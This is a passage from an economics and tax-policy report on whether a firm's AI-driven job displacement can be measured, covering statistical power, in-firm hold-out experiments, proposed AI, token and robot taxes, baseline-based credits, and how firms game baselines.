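Even with ideal controls, ordinary variation between firms would hide most effects of AI. Suppose firms' yearly employment growth has a standard deviation (its typical distance from the average) of 20 per cent, and AI reduces employment by 2 per cent. A researcher compares adopters with an equal number of non-adopters. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect, and only a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm if there is none, the researcher needs

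firms in each group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (20 / 2)² ≈ 1,570

The 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent risk and the 0.84 from the 80 per cent chance. The last term, the ratio of noise to effect, is squared, so halving the effect to 1 per cent would require four times as many firms.

Published measures of the real spread vary, partly because they measure different things. In the Census data for the 2010s, growth rates at the 10th and 90th percentiles were −0.20 and +0.23. On a normal curve these points are 2.56 standard deviations apart, which implies a standard deviation of about 17 per cent. Firms have more extreme years than they would under a normal distribution, so the true figure is higher.

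*Volatility and Dispersion in Business Growth Rates* (Davis, Haltiwanger and colleagues, 2007) measured how much a firm's employment growth varies from year to year, including the years in which it opens or closes. The figure was 29 per cent for listed companies in 1999 and 42 per cent for private ones in 2001. *The Granular Origins of Aggregate Fluctuations* (Gabaix, 2011) used a lower figure, 12 per cent, but for productivity.

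| Source of the spread | Standard deviation | Firms needed in each group to detect a 2% effect |
|---|---|---|
| Gabaix, productivity growth | 12% | about 570 |
| Census data for the 2010s, assuming a normal curve | 17% | about 1,100 |
| Assumed in the example | 20% | about 1,570 |
| Davis and colleagues, listed companies | 29% | about 3,300 |
| Davis and colleagues, private companies | 42% | about 6,900 |

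The 2 per cent effect may also be too high for the first years of adoption. Copilot reduced technical hiring by less than 0.2 per cent of a firm's total staff per quarter. Even if this continued for a year, it would add up to at most 0.8 per cent, which would take about 9,800 firms in each group to detect. Raymond and Dillon could detect Copilot's effect with far fewer firms because they looked at technical hiring, which changed much more than total employment.

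An assessor who certifies a single firm can't average away that firm's own variation. If N controls have the same spread as the firm, the standard deviation of the estimate is

20% × √(1 + 1/N)

The standard deviation of the estimate is 22.4 per cent of staff with 4 controls and 20.1 per cent with 100, and no number of controls brings it below 20. If a firm with 5,000 staff had displaced 100 of them, the 95 per cent margin on its estimate would be about 1,960 jobs either way. Close matching helps, because similar firms have good and bad years together. But the controls would have to explain 99 per cent of the variance in the firm's growth to bring the standard deviation down to 2 per cent, the size of the effect itself.

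### Roll-outs inside one firm

A firm could create its own control group by having an outsider pick teams, sites or groups of customers at random to go without the AI for a while. The assessor then compares hours per unit of work with and without the AI and applies the difference to the firm's whole output. In a staged roll-out, teams get the AI in random order, and the comparison ends when the last team gets it. Either design needs payroll and output data for each team and relies on the AI having no effect on the teams without it.

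Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, report an experiment of this kind at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba. In August 2024, the company randomly assigned 302 of 647 customer service workers to supervise an AI system that answered customers by itself, while the rest handled all their chats themselves. Under a tenth of chats were standard enough for the AI. After 17 days, chats were on average 3.2 per cent shorter for the workers with AI. The chats suitable for AI were 16.8 per cent shorter, but customers rated them 0.41 points lower on a five-point scale.

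The other chats, in which the AI played no part, were also shorter, by 1.8 per cent, and customers rated them slightly higher. The workers with AI switched away from these chats less often. Because these chats made up 94 per cent of the total, they account for about 1.7 points of the saving (0.94 × 1.8), compared with about 1.0 (0.06 × 16.8) for the chats the AI could handle. The sum falls a little short of 3.2 because each figure is a separate estimate. A study without a control group would have missed the larger part of the effect.

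Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*, tested an assistant at the same company that suggested replies for human agents to use or ignore. Chats were shorter and ratings higher, but customers came back with the same problem just as often. Chat times fell mainly for weaker agents, and the best agents' service got worse. The saving therefore depends on who gets the tool, which is a good reason for an outsider to choose the groups.

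Both experiments measured speed and quality but not jobs. Randomising workers can't show what happens to employment, because the same management decides how many people to hire for both groups. An experiment on staffing would have to randomise whole sites or departments that set their own staff numbers, and last long enough for hiring to change. Raymond and Dillon detected lower hiring a year after the contract reviews, while Alibaba gave the AI system to all its workers the day after the 17-day experiment ended.

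The published experiments also cover a narrow range of work. More than 70 per cent of them involve simple, well-defined tasks, according to del Rio-Chanona and colleagues. Productivity gains are 20 to 60 per cent in controlled trials and 15 to 30 per cent in field experiments. A firm's own roll-out is therefore a better guide to its savings than a published laboratory figure, at least for tasks it can count.

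### AI logs multiplied by a standard human time

The cheapest method multiplies the number of tasks a firm's AI completed by the time a person would have taken for each. It requires the AI system's logs and a table of standard times. It assumes that a person would otherwise have done every task at the standard speed, and that the AI did not affect any other work.

The first assumption can fail completely. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025) describes an online retailer that tested an AI agent on customers' questions before a purchase. The control group received an automatic message that no customer service was available, because the retailer reserved its few human agents for problems after a purchase. The logs would show that the AI answered thousands of customers, but nobody lost any work.

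The standard time is also ambiguous. In the agentic experiment at Alibaba, the AI handled 11,069 chats but finished only 3,874 (35 per cent) without a person taking over. The average chat lasted 462 seconds, but workers typically had three open at once and actively attended to each for only 248 seconds. The estimate of replaced work is about 1,420 hours if every chat is counted at its full length, but about 270 hours if only the chats the AI finished are counted, at the workers' active time.

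The lower figure is more defensible, but it doesn't measure lost work. Chats that a person had to take over lasted 10 to 41 per cent longer than similar chats handled by people throughout, so a count of successes misses the extra time failures take. It also leaves out the time saved on chats the AI never touched. Alibaba paid its workers for these chats whether the AI or a person handled them, so the pay records would show no loss.

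Because a firm controls its own logs, an assessor could check them against outside records. *Payrolls to Prompts* (Stevens, 2026), a study from the payments company Ramp, examines businesses' spending on AI and how it interacts with their spending on labour. Invoices are harder to alter than logs, but a rise in AI spending alongside a fall in labour costs doesn't show that one caused the other.

### The case against certifying a single firm

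The methods' weaknesses add up to a general argument:

1. A firm's displaced hours are the difference between its baseline and its actual hours.
2. Evidence for the baseline can come from the firm's own past, from other firms, or from a part of the firm that works without AI.
3. The firm's own past and other firms predict its employment with errors much larger than the effect of AI.
4. No part of the firm works without AI and is otherwise comparable.
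5. Therefore nobody can certify one firm's displaced hours with an error that is small compared with the figure itself.

The third and fourth premises are the weak points. Past data and comparisons with other firms are good enough when the effect is very large. If a firm's growth typically varies by 20 per cent, AI would have to eliminate more than half of its jobs before an assessor had an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect, even if the assessor knew the average growth of similar firms exactly. A translation agency might lose that share of its jobs, but the assessor would still have to rule out causes other than AI.

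The method also fails for large firms, because their growth rates still vary too much. According to *Scaling behavior in economics*, the spread of growth rates shrinks only with about the fifth root of a company's size. If the standard deviation is 20 per cent for a firm with 100 staff, it would be about 8 per cent for a firm with 10,000, compared with 2 per cent for the average of 100 independent firms with 100 staff each. Gabaix treats the spread as roughly the same for firms of all sizes.

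The best counterexample is a large firm with standard tasks and a randomised hold-out group, because it supplies the comparison that is missing according to the fourth premise. Suppose an insurer has 10,000 claims handlers in 200 equal teams and sends each claim to a team at random. An outside assessor randomly picks 20 teams to work without AI for a year. The year's claims would take 16 million hours without AI, and AI cuts the time per claim by 20 per cent.

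If teams' hours per claim typically differ by 10 per cent, the estimated saving has a margin of error of about 4.6 percentage points. The 180 teams with AI have saved about 2.9 million hours, give or take 0.7 million, or about a quarter. This is far more accurate than any of the other methods, and comparing each team with its own earlier record would narrow the margin further. The hold-out would require about 320,000 extra hours of work, which would cost the insurer about 7.7 million dollars at 24 dollars an hour.

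This refutes the general argument, but only in favourable conditions. If AI saved 2 per cent instead of 20, the margin of error would be more than twice the effect. Detecting that effect reliably would take about 390 teams in each group, but the insurer has only 200 in total. Many of its other staff, such as lawyers and managers, do work that no team can repeat under the same conditions.

The hold-out also measures something narrower than displacement. In the support-desk example, it would have shown whether AI or better training made the staff faster, but not how many tickets customers would have sent without AI. The assessor could assign customers instead of claims to the AI, and learn whether the AI's service attracts more contacts or keeps people from leaving. But if the insurer uses its savings to cut prices for everyone, both groups pay less, and the assessor can't tell from the experiment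 how much business the insurer would have had without AI.

A hold-out also becomes less useful over time. After several years, the teams without AI would be using software that every competitor had abandoned, and their managers might have stopped replacing staff because they expected the AI to arrive. An assessor can therefore sometimes certify how much labour AI saved on this year's claims, but not the hours it displaced.

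### How accurate each use needs the figure to be

Official statistics can be accurate despite large errors for individual firms if those errors cancel out. The Census Bureau's records cover about 5.7 million firms, so noise is not the main obstacle to measuring an effect, even one of less than 1 per cent. These records could also improve on comparisons of occupations, which are limited to a few hundred occupations and where Meng and Chen found that the margin of error was still too wide.

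Bias is harder to deal with. A simple comparison of all adopters with all non-adopters would repeat the contradictory results for Copilot, but with narrower margins of error. Statisticians would need adoption dates set by something like a contract schedule. Raymond and Dillon point out that AI suppliers routinely sell upgrades through such contracts, so researchers could repeat the method for newer tools. But the method would still miss jobs gained or lost at other firms.

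To aid a sector, a government only needs an estimate accurate enough to tell whether the sector has crossed a threshold. Suppose it offers retraining when AI has cut a sector's employment by 5 per cent. With a spread of 17 per cent, comparing about 180 adopters with 180 similar firms would be enough to detect that loss. Most large sectors have that many firms, but many small ones don't. Some of the aid would go to workers who lost their jobs for other reasons, which is a small drawback because they could use it too.

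Calculating a tax bill requires a figure for one firm. If the tax is 1,000 dollars per displaced job, the firm that displaced 100 of its 5,000 staff should pay 100,000 dollars. But a typical error in a baseline from control firms would be 1,000 jobs, or a million dollars in tax.

| Use | Accuracy needed | Methods that could provide it |
|---|---|---|
| Public statistics | Correct on average, with a known margin of error | Control firms, if adoption dates are close to random; hold-out results from many firms |
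| Aid to a sector | Correct side of a threshold | Control firms, in sectors with several hundred firms |
| A firm's tax bill | Close to the true figure for that firm | A hold-out group, for large operations with standard tasks and big savings |

Last year's headcount, the sector benchmark and AI logs don't appear in the table because none of them can isolate AI's effect on employment.

The hold-out is the only method that comes close to the accuracy a tax bill needs, and most employers are too small to use it. A firm with 30 support staff can't keep enough people away from AI to learn anything from comparing them with the rest. A tax that relied on hold-outs would apply mainly to big call centres and claims departments, and two firms that displaced the same share of their staff could face different rules because of their size.

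## Taxes that need a counterfactual baseline and taxes that do not

Few of the proposed taxes on AI would need a certified figure for how much labour each firm has replaced with AI. Of the 34 Ramzanali lists, only four are automation taxes on employers: a robot tax, equal tax treatment of labour and capital, a layoff tax and a surcharge for displaced workers. Most of the others fall on things that an authority can measure without asking whether anyone lost a job, such as a data centre's electricity use or an AI company's revenue. These taxes are easier to assess, but they also fall on firms whose AI has replaced nobody.

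### New York's displacement surcharge

The New York State Senate's *New York workforce stabilization act* (2025), bill S1854, would tax displacement directly. A corporation would pay 2 per cent of its business income once enough of its employees had lost their jobs, or a substantial part of their hours, to automation. The threshold is 25 employees at firms with 100 to 250 staff, 50 at firms with up to 500, 100 at firms with up to 1,000, and 250 at larger firms.

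A firm with 1,200 staff and a business income of 100 million dollars would owe nothing if it displaced 249 people, but 2 million dollars if it displaced 250. Displacing another 500 would add nothing to the bill. The threshold also jumps with firm size. A firm with 1,000 staff would owe the surcharge after displacing 100 people, but a firm with 1,001 could displace 249 without paying.

The bill gives no method for deciding whether a firm has reached the threshold. The losses must be "due to" automation, but the bill does not say how large a part automation must have played. If a firm lays off 300 people and 200 of them would have kept their jobs without AI, it owes either 2 million dollars or nothing, depending on how a court reads "due to". The bill also sets no period for counting losses, so a firm that replaces 50 people a year might never reach 250, or might reach it in the fifth year.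 Its definition of automation covers any system that uses algorithms to "automate, support, or replace human labor", which would include a spreadsheet.

With the 20 per cent spread assumed earlier, a baseline from similar firms would typically be off by about 240 jobs for a firm with 1,200 staff, which is nearly the whole 250-job threshold. If the errors are normally distributed, about 15 per cent of such firms that had displaced no one would seem to have displaced at least 250 people. Legislators could remove the jump in tax at the threshold by charging 8,000 dollars for each displaced worker, which also comes to 2 million at 250. But an error of 240 workers would still change the tax bill by 1.9 million dollars.

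The state would probably start with estimates from the firm that would pay the tax. The bill would require employers with more than 100 staff to file an impact assessment before they use any AI and at least every two years afterwards. Each assessment would have to estimate how many employees AI has displaced and how many it will displace.

One of the bill's exemptions works as a rough counterfactual test. The state may waive the surcharge for a firm that the Department of Labor finds to be short of workers, and AI at such a firm may well be doing work that nobody was available to do. The bill also contains a second 2 per cent surcharge that needs no count of lost jobs. It applies to any corporation that uses AI for data mining, which includes searching a single database for patterns, even if the corporation has replaced nobody.

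### Taxing the wage a person would have earned

Xavier Oberson, a Swiss professor of tax law, has proposed taxing robots on the salary that a person would have earned for the same work. At the support desk described earlier, the AI resolved 200,000 tickets at a running cost of 1 dollar each. Staff who resolved three tickets an hour at 24 dollars an hour would have earned 1.6 million dollars for the same work. The employer's and worker's shares of American payroll taxes for social security and Medicare total 15.3 per cent. At that rate, the tax on the staff's salary would be about 245,000 dollars, which is more than the 200,000 dollars the AI cost to run.

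This tax doesn't depend on whether the firm would have hired anyone. It does need a rate for converting tasks into hours, so it has the same faults as multiplying AI logs by a standard human time. The online retailer whose AI answered questions that its staff would have ignored would pay tax on the wages of people it never meant to employ. The rate also becomes harder to set as the technology spreads, because once AI does nearly all of some kind of work, there is no current wage or typical human speed to base it on.

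Ahn (2024), in *Navigating the future of work*, suggests that a robot tax may require giving robots legal personhood, as a basis for taxing them rather than to grant them human rights. Personhood might clarify who owes the tax, but it would not show how much of the robot's work a person would otherwise have done.

### Credits for doing more than before

Governments have long paid firms against a baseline taken from the firm's own past. Since 1981 the United States has given firms a tax credit for increasing their research. The original credit was 25 per cent of a firm's research spending above its average for the previous three years.

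This baseline undid most of the incentive. An extra dollar of research earned 25 cents at once, but it raised the baseline by a third of a dollar in each of the next three years, which cut the firm's credit by 8.3 cents each year. The firm gained only from the delay, worth about 4 cents at an interest rate of 10 per cent. In 1989 Congress tied the baseline to the firm's research and sales in the mid-1980s instead. Firms may now choose a simpler credit of 14 per cent on spending above half of their three-year average. A firm that spends 100 million dollars every year can therefore collect 7 million dollars a year without changing its spending.

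The General Accounting Office, which audits spending for Congress, estimated in 1989 that the credit cost 7 billion dollars between 1981 and 1985 and produced 1 to 2.5 billion of additional research. At a rate of 25 per cent, 7 billion dollars of credits implies 28 billion of claimed increases, of which only 4 to 9 per cent were additional. Later studies found a stronger response. The economists Bronwyn Hall and John Van Reenen concluded in a 2000 survey that a dollar of credit produces about a dollar of additional research. Even then, at a 20 per cent rate, four-fifths of the credited research would have happened anyway. This is the credit's normal result, which Salzman and Weisbach call "buying the base", but the credit may still be good policy because other firms benefit from the research too.

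The New Jobs Tax Credit of 1977 and 1978 set its baseline at 102 per cent of a firm's employment in the previous year. For each worker above that number, the employer could claim half of the first 4,200 dollars of wages, up to 100,000 dollars per firm. A firm that would have grown from 100 workers to 106 anyway could claim the credit for four of them. A firm that expected to shrink from 100 workers to 80 would have received nothing for keeping ten more, because it would still have been below the baseline.

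Jeffrey Perloff and Michael Wachter found that firms that knew about the credit grew about 3 per cent more than firms that did not. This probably overstates the effect, because growing firms had more reason to find out about the credit. Suppose the credit raised every firm's growth by 3 percentage points, from an average of 2 per cent, and that growth rates had the 17 per cent spread of the Census data. Without the limit per firm, employers would have claimed for new jobs equal to 8.4 per cent of the workforce, but the credit would have created jobs equal to only 3 per cent. Nearly two-thirds of the money would have paid for jobs that firms would have added without the credit.

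A moving baseline would create a further problem for a tax on displaced jobs. If a firm permanently cut 100 jobs and paid tax on the shortfall from its average headcount over the previous three years, it would pay for 100 jobs in the first year, 67 in the second, 33 in the third and none after that.

### Charging for layoffs whatever the cause

American states already tax employers more heavily if they lay off more people. They fund unemployment insurance mainly through a payroll tax, and they raise an employer's rate when its former workers draw more benefits. This is called experience rating. The state doesn't need to know whether a worker lost the job to software, imports or a bad year. It only needs to know who claimed benefits, and it has that record because it paid them. (Workers who quit or whom the employer dismissed for misconduct generally don't count.)

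A legislature that wanted employers to bear more of the cost of layoffs could raise the maximum rate, since a firm already at the maximum pays nothing extra for the next layoff. The higher rate would apply both to a bakery that laid off workers after losing its biggest customer and to an insurer that laid off workers after buying a chatbot. Taxing both is easier to defend than taxing a firm because of a mistaken finding about AI, since both have put people on benefits.

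The main objection to experience rating is that it discourages hiring. *When Taxing AI, Don't Reinvent the Wheel*, a paper by Muresianu for the Tax Foundation, an American think tank, argues that it makes employers avoid risky recruits, such as people changing careers, and use contractors outside the insurance system. Muresianu would reduce or abolish it. The objection matters especially for AI, because the decline in employment among young workers came mostly from reduced hiring. A higher charge on layoffs would not apply to reduced hiring and could worsen it, since an employer unsure whether it will need a trainee in two years would face a larger bill if it had to lay the trainee off.

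It would also miss jobs that employers don't refill after someone leaves. According to Fortune (2026), Americans left jobs about 63 million times in 2025, including quits and retirements as well as layoffs.

### Taxes on tokens and computing power

A tax on AI use requires no information about workers. Businesses that buy AI services usually pay for each token, so suppliers already measure and bill usage. The labour-law blog OnLabor describes the price of a token as essentially the "wage paid for machine labor". A related proposal, the compute tax, would apply to the computing power that companies use to train or run models.

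Representative Greg Casar's bill, the AI Tax and Work Protection Act, would tax an AI company 2 per cent of the value of its tokens or 3 per cent of its revenue from AI services, whichever is more. Osmonbekov reports that these rates apply while unemployment is at or below 5 per cent and increase as it rises above that level. PRIA's online summary, *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, adds that the bill measures unemployment by U-4, which also counts people who have stopped looking for work because they think there are no jobs for them. The money would go to a new agency that pays for jobs in fields such as housing and child care.

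Linking the tax rate to unemployment means nobody has to decide whether AI caused the job losses, because the rate would rise in the same way after a banking crisis. But the rate might hardly move even if AI did reduce employment, because, on Meng and Chen's assumptions, very few lost jobs show up as unemployment in any one month. U-4, which also includes discouraged workers, would count a few more, but not a graduate who went back to university because they had no job offer.

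The bill does need a counterfactual for open-weight models, which developers publish for anyone to download and run. Representative Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026) says that, because there is no sale of tokens to tax, the company running the model pays instead, but only if it uses the model "to reduce workforce costs". To collect this part of the tax, the authority would need to know what the company's workforce would have cost without the model.

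At these rates the tax would barely affect a decision to replace someone. If the supplier passed on the whole tax, the support desk would pay an extra 3 cents for each ticket the AI resolved. The employer's payroll tax on a ticket that a person answers is about 61 cents, or 7.65 per cent of 8 dollars. Casar wants the bill to help cancel out the tax advantage of automating a job, but a token tax would need a rate of about 61 per cent to cancel it fully here. The bill is better understood as a way to raise money. Casar points out that, unlike a tax on profits, it would bring in revenue even if employers dismissed workers before AI companies made any profit. This is an advantage because, according to Ramzanali, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI currently pay no federal corporate income tax.

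### What counts as a token or a robot

A tax needs a unit, and neither robots nor tokens have an obvious one. "What counts as one robot?" asks the economist Douglas Holtz-Eakin in Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026). Six mechanical arms under one controller could count as one robot or six.

Tokens are less precise than they look because each developer decides how its models split up text. The same text might be 1,000 tokens for one model and 1,300 for another. Many models also produce long passages of reasoning before they answer, so two systems could do the same job with very different numbers of tokens. Tom Steyer, who was running for governor of California, proposed a tax of a fraction of a cent on each unit of data. Under that tax, the system that used more tokens would owe more for the same work.

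Casar's bill mostly avoids this problem because it taxes the value of tokens, not their number. An auditor can check a price between independent companies much more easily than a count of tokens. A company that uses its own model pays no such price, so somebody would have to estimate the tokens' market value. The equivalent for a robot would be a tax on its purchase price, which is a tax on equipment.

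Supporters also disagree about whose tokens to tax. Korinek and Lockwood, in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, would for now tax only those that consumers buy. They rely on Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees's 1971 result on production efficiency. If a government taxes what firms use in production, some firms will switch to a costlier method to avoid the tax, and the economy will produce less from the same resources. A tax on final sales can raise the same money without this waste. A tax on business inputs also builds up along the supply chain. For example, a tax on an insurer's tokens raises the price of insurance, which raises the costs of the firms that buy it.

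*The future of tax policy* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) proposes taxing consumer chatbots but not AI systems in manufacturing or research. The exemption would cover most of the AI that could replace an employee. Steyer's campaign wanted to tax large-scale corporate use instead of consumers. Both are token taxes. The consumer version would raise money without discouraging firms from replacing staff. The corporate version would discourage replacement but would also tax tools that only help people work.

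Korinek and Lockwood allow two exceptions. If AI systems eventually use much of the economy's output for their own purposes, a government may have to tax their computing power directly, because little of that output would reach consumers. Korinek and Lockwood also cite Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, who find that taxing technologies that replace workers can steer inventors towards technologies that help workers. This works only while human labour still has substantial value.

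### Equal taxes on labour and equipment

A government could also change the taxes that make machines cheap compared with people, without taxing AI itself. *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo, 2020) estimates that the United States taxed labour at an effective rate of 25.5 per cent, or 33.5 per cent counting the benefits that people lose when they work. The rate on software and equipment fell from about 20 per cent in 2000 to 5 per cent after the tax reforms of 2017. About half of that fall came from rules that let firms deduct the cost of equipment sooner. In 2025 Congress made full deduction in the first year permanent (MIT Stone Center, *How the US tax code incentivizes companies to replace workers with AI*, 2026).

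Taxing labour and capital equally needs no counterfactual, because payrolls and equipment purchases are already on firms' tax returns. In the model of Acemoglu and colleagues, the best rates would be 18.22 per cent on labour and 26.65 per cent on capital. Moving to those rates would raise employment by about 4 per cent, although the welfare gain would be worth only 0.38 per cent of consumption. The MIT Stone Center calculates from the same model that the capital tax cuts between 2000 and the mid-2010s cost the government over 162,000 dollars per job created, while labour tax cuts with the same total cost would have created jobs for less than 46,000 dollars each.

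Critics dispute the gap between 25.5 and 5 per cent. Michel, in *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas*, points out that firms have always deducted wages immediately. With a profits tax of 21 per cent, a firm that spends 100 dollars saves 21 dollars in tax whether it buys an hour of work or a piece of software, so full, immediate deduction only gives equipment the same treatment as wages. The payroll tax falls on people and not on machines, but Michel says economists generally expect workers to bear it through lower pay, in which case it does not make hiring more expensive. Watson, in *Increasing the Tax Burden on Capital Investment and Automation Hurts Workers*, adds that the average tax rate on capital is a poor guide to the rate on the next investment, which is what a firm considers when deciding whether to buy a machine.

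The critics are right about deductions, but the comparison also depends on how a firm finances a machine and how workers respond to tax. Korinek and Lockwood, who oppose robot taxes for now, note that a firm can deduct the interest on a loan as well as the equipment it buys with the loan. The effective tax on the investment can then be negative, which is a subsidy. A tax that workers bear in lower pay also discourages some of them from working, and the model of Acemoglu and colleagues counts that loss. The tax code therefore probably does favour machines, but in a firm's own choice between a person and a machine, the advantage is smaller than a comparison of 25.5 with 5 per cent suggests.

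### How high a robot tax should be

If the taxes on labour and capital are already at their best levels, Acemoglu and colleagues find no reason to tax automation as well, apart from special cases. The argument for an automation tax begins when taxes on labour are too high and the government cannot lower them enough:

1. High taxes on labour lead firms to automate some tasks in which a machine is barely cheaper than a person.
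2. Preventing that automation costs the economy very little, because the machine saved very little.
3. The people who keep those tasks would otherwise have worked less than is best for society.
4. A tax that stops only the least useful automation therefore does more good than harm.

With American taxes as they were in the 2010s, the best automation tax in the model is 10.15 per cent, which would raise employment by 1.14 per cent. Under this tax, a firm would automate a task only if that cut its unit cost by more than 10.15 per cent. At the support desk, a person costs 8 dollars a ticket. The firm would keep the person if AI cost 7.50 dollars, a saving of 6 per cent, but would switch if AI cost 6 dollars, a saving of 25 per cent.

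Other economists have studied robot taxes as a way to share income more equally, and they favour small or temporary ones. Arnaud Costinot and Iván Werning put the best rate between 1 and 3.7 per cent. Joao Guerreiro, Sergio Rebelo and Pedro Teles find that a government should tax robots only until the people who trained for routine jobs have retired. All of these estimates predate the current generation of AI systems, so the principles probably apply to those systems better than the numbers do.

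A token tax is a poor substitute for the model's automation tax, which applies only to tasks in which people have the advantage. To collect the automation tax, an authority would have to know what each task would cost if a person did it, which is another counterfactual. A token tax falls on the AI's running cost instead. At the support desk, the AI's cost of 7.50 dollars might consist of 1 dollar for running it and 6.50 dollars for fixing its mistakes. A token tax would then need a rate above 50 per cent to keep the person in the job, and the same rate would apply to AI that makes few mistakes and saves a great deal.

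### The case against a special tax on AI

Several tax experts think governments should not single out AI. In *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, a Tax Policy Center article, Gordon and Patel argue that lawmakers want one tax both to slow AI down and to raise a lot of money, but a tax that sharply reduces the use of AI leaves little to tax. A compute tax would also discourage the training that improves models, and it would raise less as training became more efficient.

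They would instead tax income from capital more heavily, because AI's gains are likely to go there. They cite scenarios by Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner in which AI would reduce federal debt in 2056 by 39 to 49 percentage points of GDP, from a projected 175 per cent. The reduction would be largest when income moved from workers to owners. If the government taxed the owners' gains at ordinary rates, debt would fall below its present share of about 101 per cent. A tax on capital income also has the advantage that nobody has to decide which profits came from AI.

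Muresianu objects that a special tax would slow the spread of a useful technology, as a tax on railways would have done in the nineteenth century. The Tax Foundation paper also argues that the evidence of large job losses is too weak to justify one. That is a good reason not to tax AI heavily now, but a weaker reason to rule out a low tax, because a government can raise an existing tax much faster than it can design a new one during a crisis.

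Choi and Connell (2026), in *AI Deceleration (or Acceleration) by Taxation*, argue that any fixed policy is fragile because nobody knows whether AI will mostly replace workers or mostly help them. They apply this to the faster deductions for AI hardware as well as to bans on data centres, so leaving the tax code unchanged is also risky.

Some supporters reply that existing taxes do not work well enough to rely on. Jeremy Bearer-Friend, a law professor, told Bloomberg Government that the corporate income tax already fails to reach large multinational companies. In Chicago Booth Review's *How Taxing AI Could Save Jobs* (2026), the economist Raghuram Rajan recommends a token tax that starts low and rises with experience, to offset the payroll tax that firms pay on people but not on AI. Rajan would also let firms reduce the token tax with a credit for additional training. That credit would again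 need a baseline, because someone would have to decide which training is additional.

Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, argue that a tax on AI need not be only Pigouvian, that is, designed to make those who cause a harm pay for it. Whether a tax is Pigouvian largely decides whether it needs a counterfactual. A Pigouvian tax on displacement should equal the harm, so setting it requires an estimate of how much work people lost. A tax that only raises money for public purposes can use any base that is easy to measure and hard to escape.

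### What a metered tax gives up

| Levy | What the authority must measure | Who would pay without having replaced anyone |
|---|---|---|
| New York's displacement surcharge | Jobs and hours lost because of automation | Firms whose layoffs had other causes |
| Tax on imputed salaries | The AI's tasks, and a person's time and pay for each | Firms whose AI does work that nobody would have done |
| Charge against past employment | Past and present payroll | Firms that shrank for other reasons |
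| Layoff-based insurance rates | Benefits paid to former workers | Firms that laid people off for other reasons |
| Token or AI revenue tax | AI companies' sales | Users whose AI helps staff or does new work |
| Equal taxes on labour and equipment | Payroll and equipment spending | Any firm that buys equipment |

Like a carbon tax, a token tax charges for what happened and needs no estimate of what would have happened otherwise. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm whoever emits it, so a carbon tax can charge for the harm by counting tonnes, but tokens differ in their effects. The shopkeeper and the law firm in the earlier example, who asked for the same lease, would pay about the same tax, although only the law firm had replaced anyone. Most of the AI-using firms in the Census survey used AI only to help their staff, and they would pay the tax too.

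The burden of a metered tax on firms that have replaced nobody depends on the rate. At 3 per cent, such a firm would pay 3,000 dollars if it spent 100,000 dollars a year on AI. That is small and predictable compared with New York's surcharge, under which a mistaken count could cost a firm with 1,200 staff 2 million dollars. At the 61 per cent needed to offset the payroll tax at the support desk, the firm that had replaced nobody would pay 61,000 dollars. A metered tax is therefore a reasonable way to raise money at a low rate, but a costly way to discourage firms from replacing people.

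A government that mainly wants to discourage replacement could cut the payroll tax instead. Removing the employer's 61 cents per ticket would reduce the AI's advantage as much as a 61 per cent token tax would, and the government would not have to define a token or charge the shopkeeper. But the cut would be expensive, because it would also apply to millions of jobs that AI does not threaten. Bloomberg Government reports that payroll taxes will bring in about 1.8 trillion dollars in 2026, compared with 404 billion from corporate taxes, so even a modest cut would lose a large amount of revenue that another tax would have to replace.

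## How firms could be expected to game a measure of AI substitution

A firm whose tax or subsidy depends on a measure can change what the measure records, as the refrigerant factories did when they made extra waste gas to burn. New York's displacement surcharge and similar taxes are still proposals, so nobody has yet seen firms game them. The documented cases below come from electricity markets, labour law and unemployment insurance, and the AI versions are inferences from them.

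### One firm under a tax and a subsidy

Suppose an insurer has 500 claims handlers and could buy an AI system that would do the work of 60 of them. Its business is otherwise steady.

Under a tax of 10,000 dollars per displaced job, an insurer that buys the system and cuts its staff from 500 to 440 owes 600,000 dollars. It has a reason to say that insurance claims were falling and that 45 of the 60 jobs would have gone anyway. If the tax authority believes this, the bill drops to 150,000 dollars.

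Now suppose the government instead pays a firm 10,000 dollars for each job it keeps that AI could have taken. The insurer keeps all 500 handlers, which entitles it to 600,000 dollars if it would otherwise have bought the system. This time it gains by exaggerating, and it collects 1.5 million dollars if it says the system could have replaced 150 people. If it never intended to buy the system, it is entitled to nothing, and the whole payment is what Salzman and Weisbach say people call "windfall profits" in subsidies and non-additionality in offsets.

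If an agency accepted the insurer's own figures, it would record the same software as replacing 15 people under the tax and 150 under the subsidy. A rule that corrects one error would worsen the other. For example, if the agency always assumed the highest plausible displacement, it would collect more of the tax that firms owe but overpay the subsidy.

Firms can respond to such incentives by evasion, by lawful avoidance or by really changing what they do. A firm that invents a fall in claims is evading the rule. A firm avoids the rule lawfully when it arranges dates, contracts or companies so that the rule does not apply, while people do much the same work as before. A real change means the firm hires, dismisses or buys differently because of the rule. This can be what legislators wanted, as when a firm keeps people so as not to pay the tax, but it can also eliminate jobs the firm would otherwise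 have kept.

### Shifting the baseline

From 2005, New England's grid operator paid large electricity users to draw less power from the grid at busy times. Like an offset scheme, it paid for the difference between a baseline and a meter reading. A new participant's baseline was its average use of grid power between 7 a.m. and 6 p.m. over its first five working days. The operator then updated the baseline with later readings, but left out any day on which it had accepted the participant's offer to cut its use.

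Two paper mills in Maine exploited both rules, according to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees American wholesale power markets. FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2013) concerns one of them, Rumford Paper, which normally generated nearly all its own electricity. During the five days in July 2007, the mill turned its generator down by 30 to 40 megawatts and bought the missing power from the grid for about 120,000 dollars. It then ran the generator as usual and claimed the drop in its purchases as a reduction. The mill made an offer almost every working day at the lowest permitted price, so the operator kept accepting and the inflated baseline stayed in place. In just over six months the mill received 2.84 million dollars, about 24 times what the five days cost.

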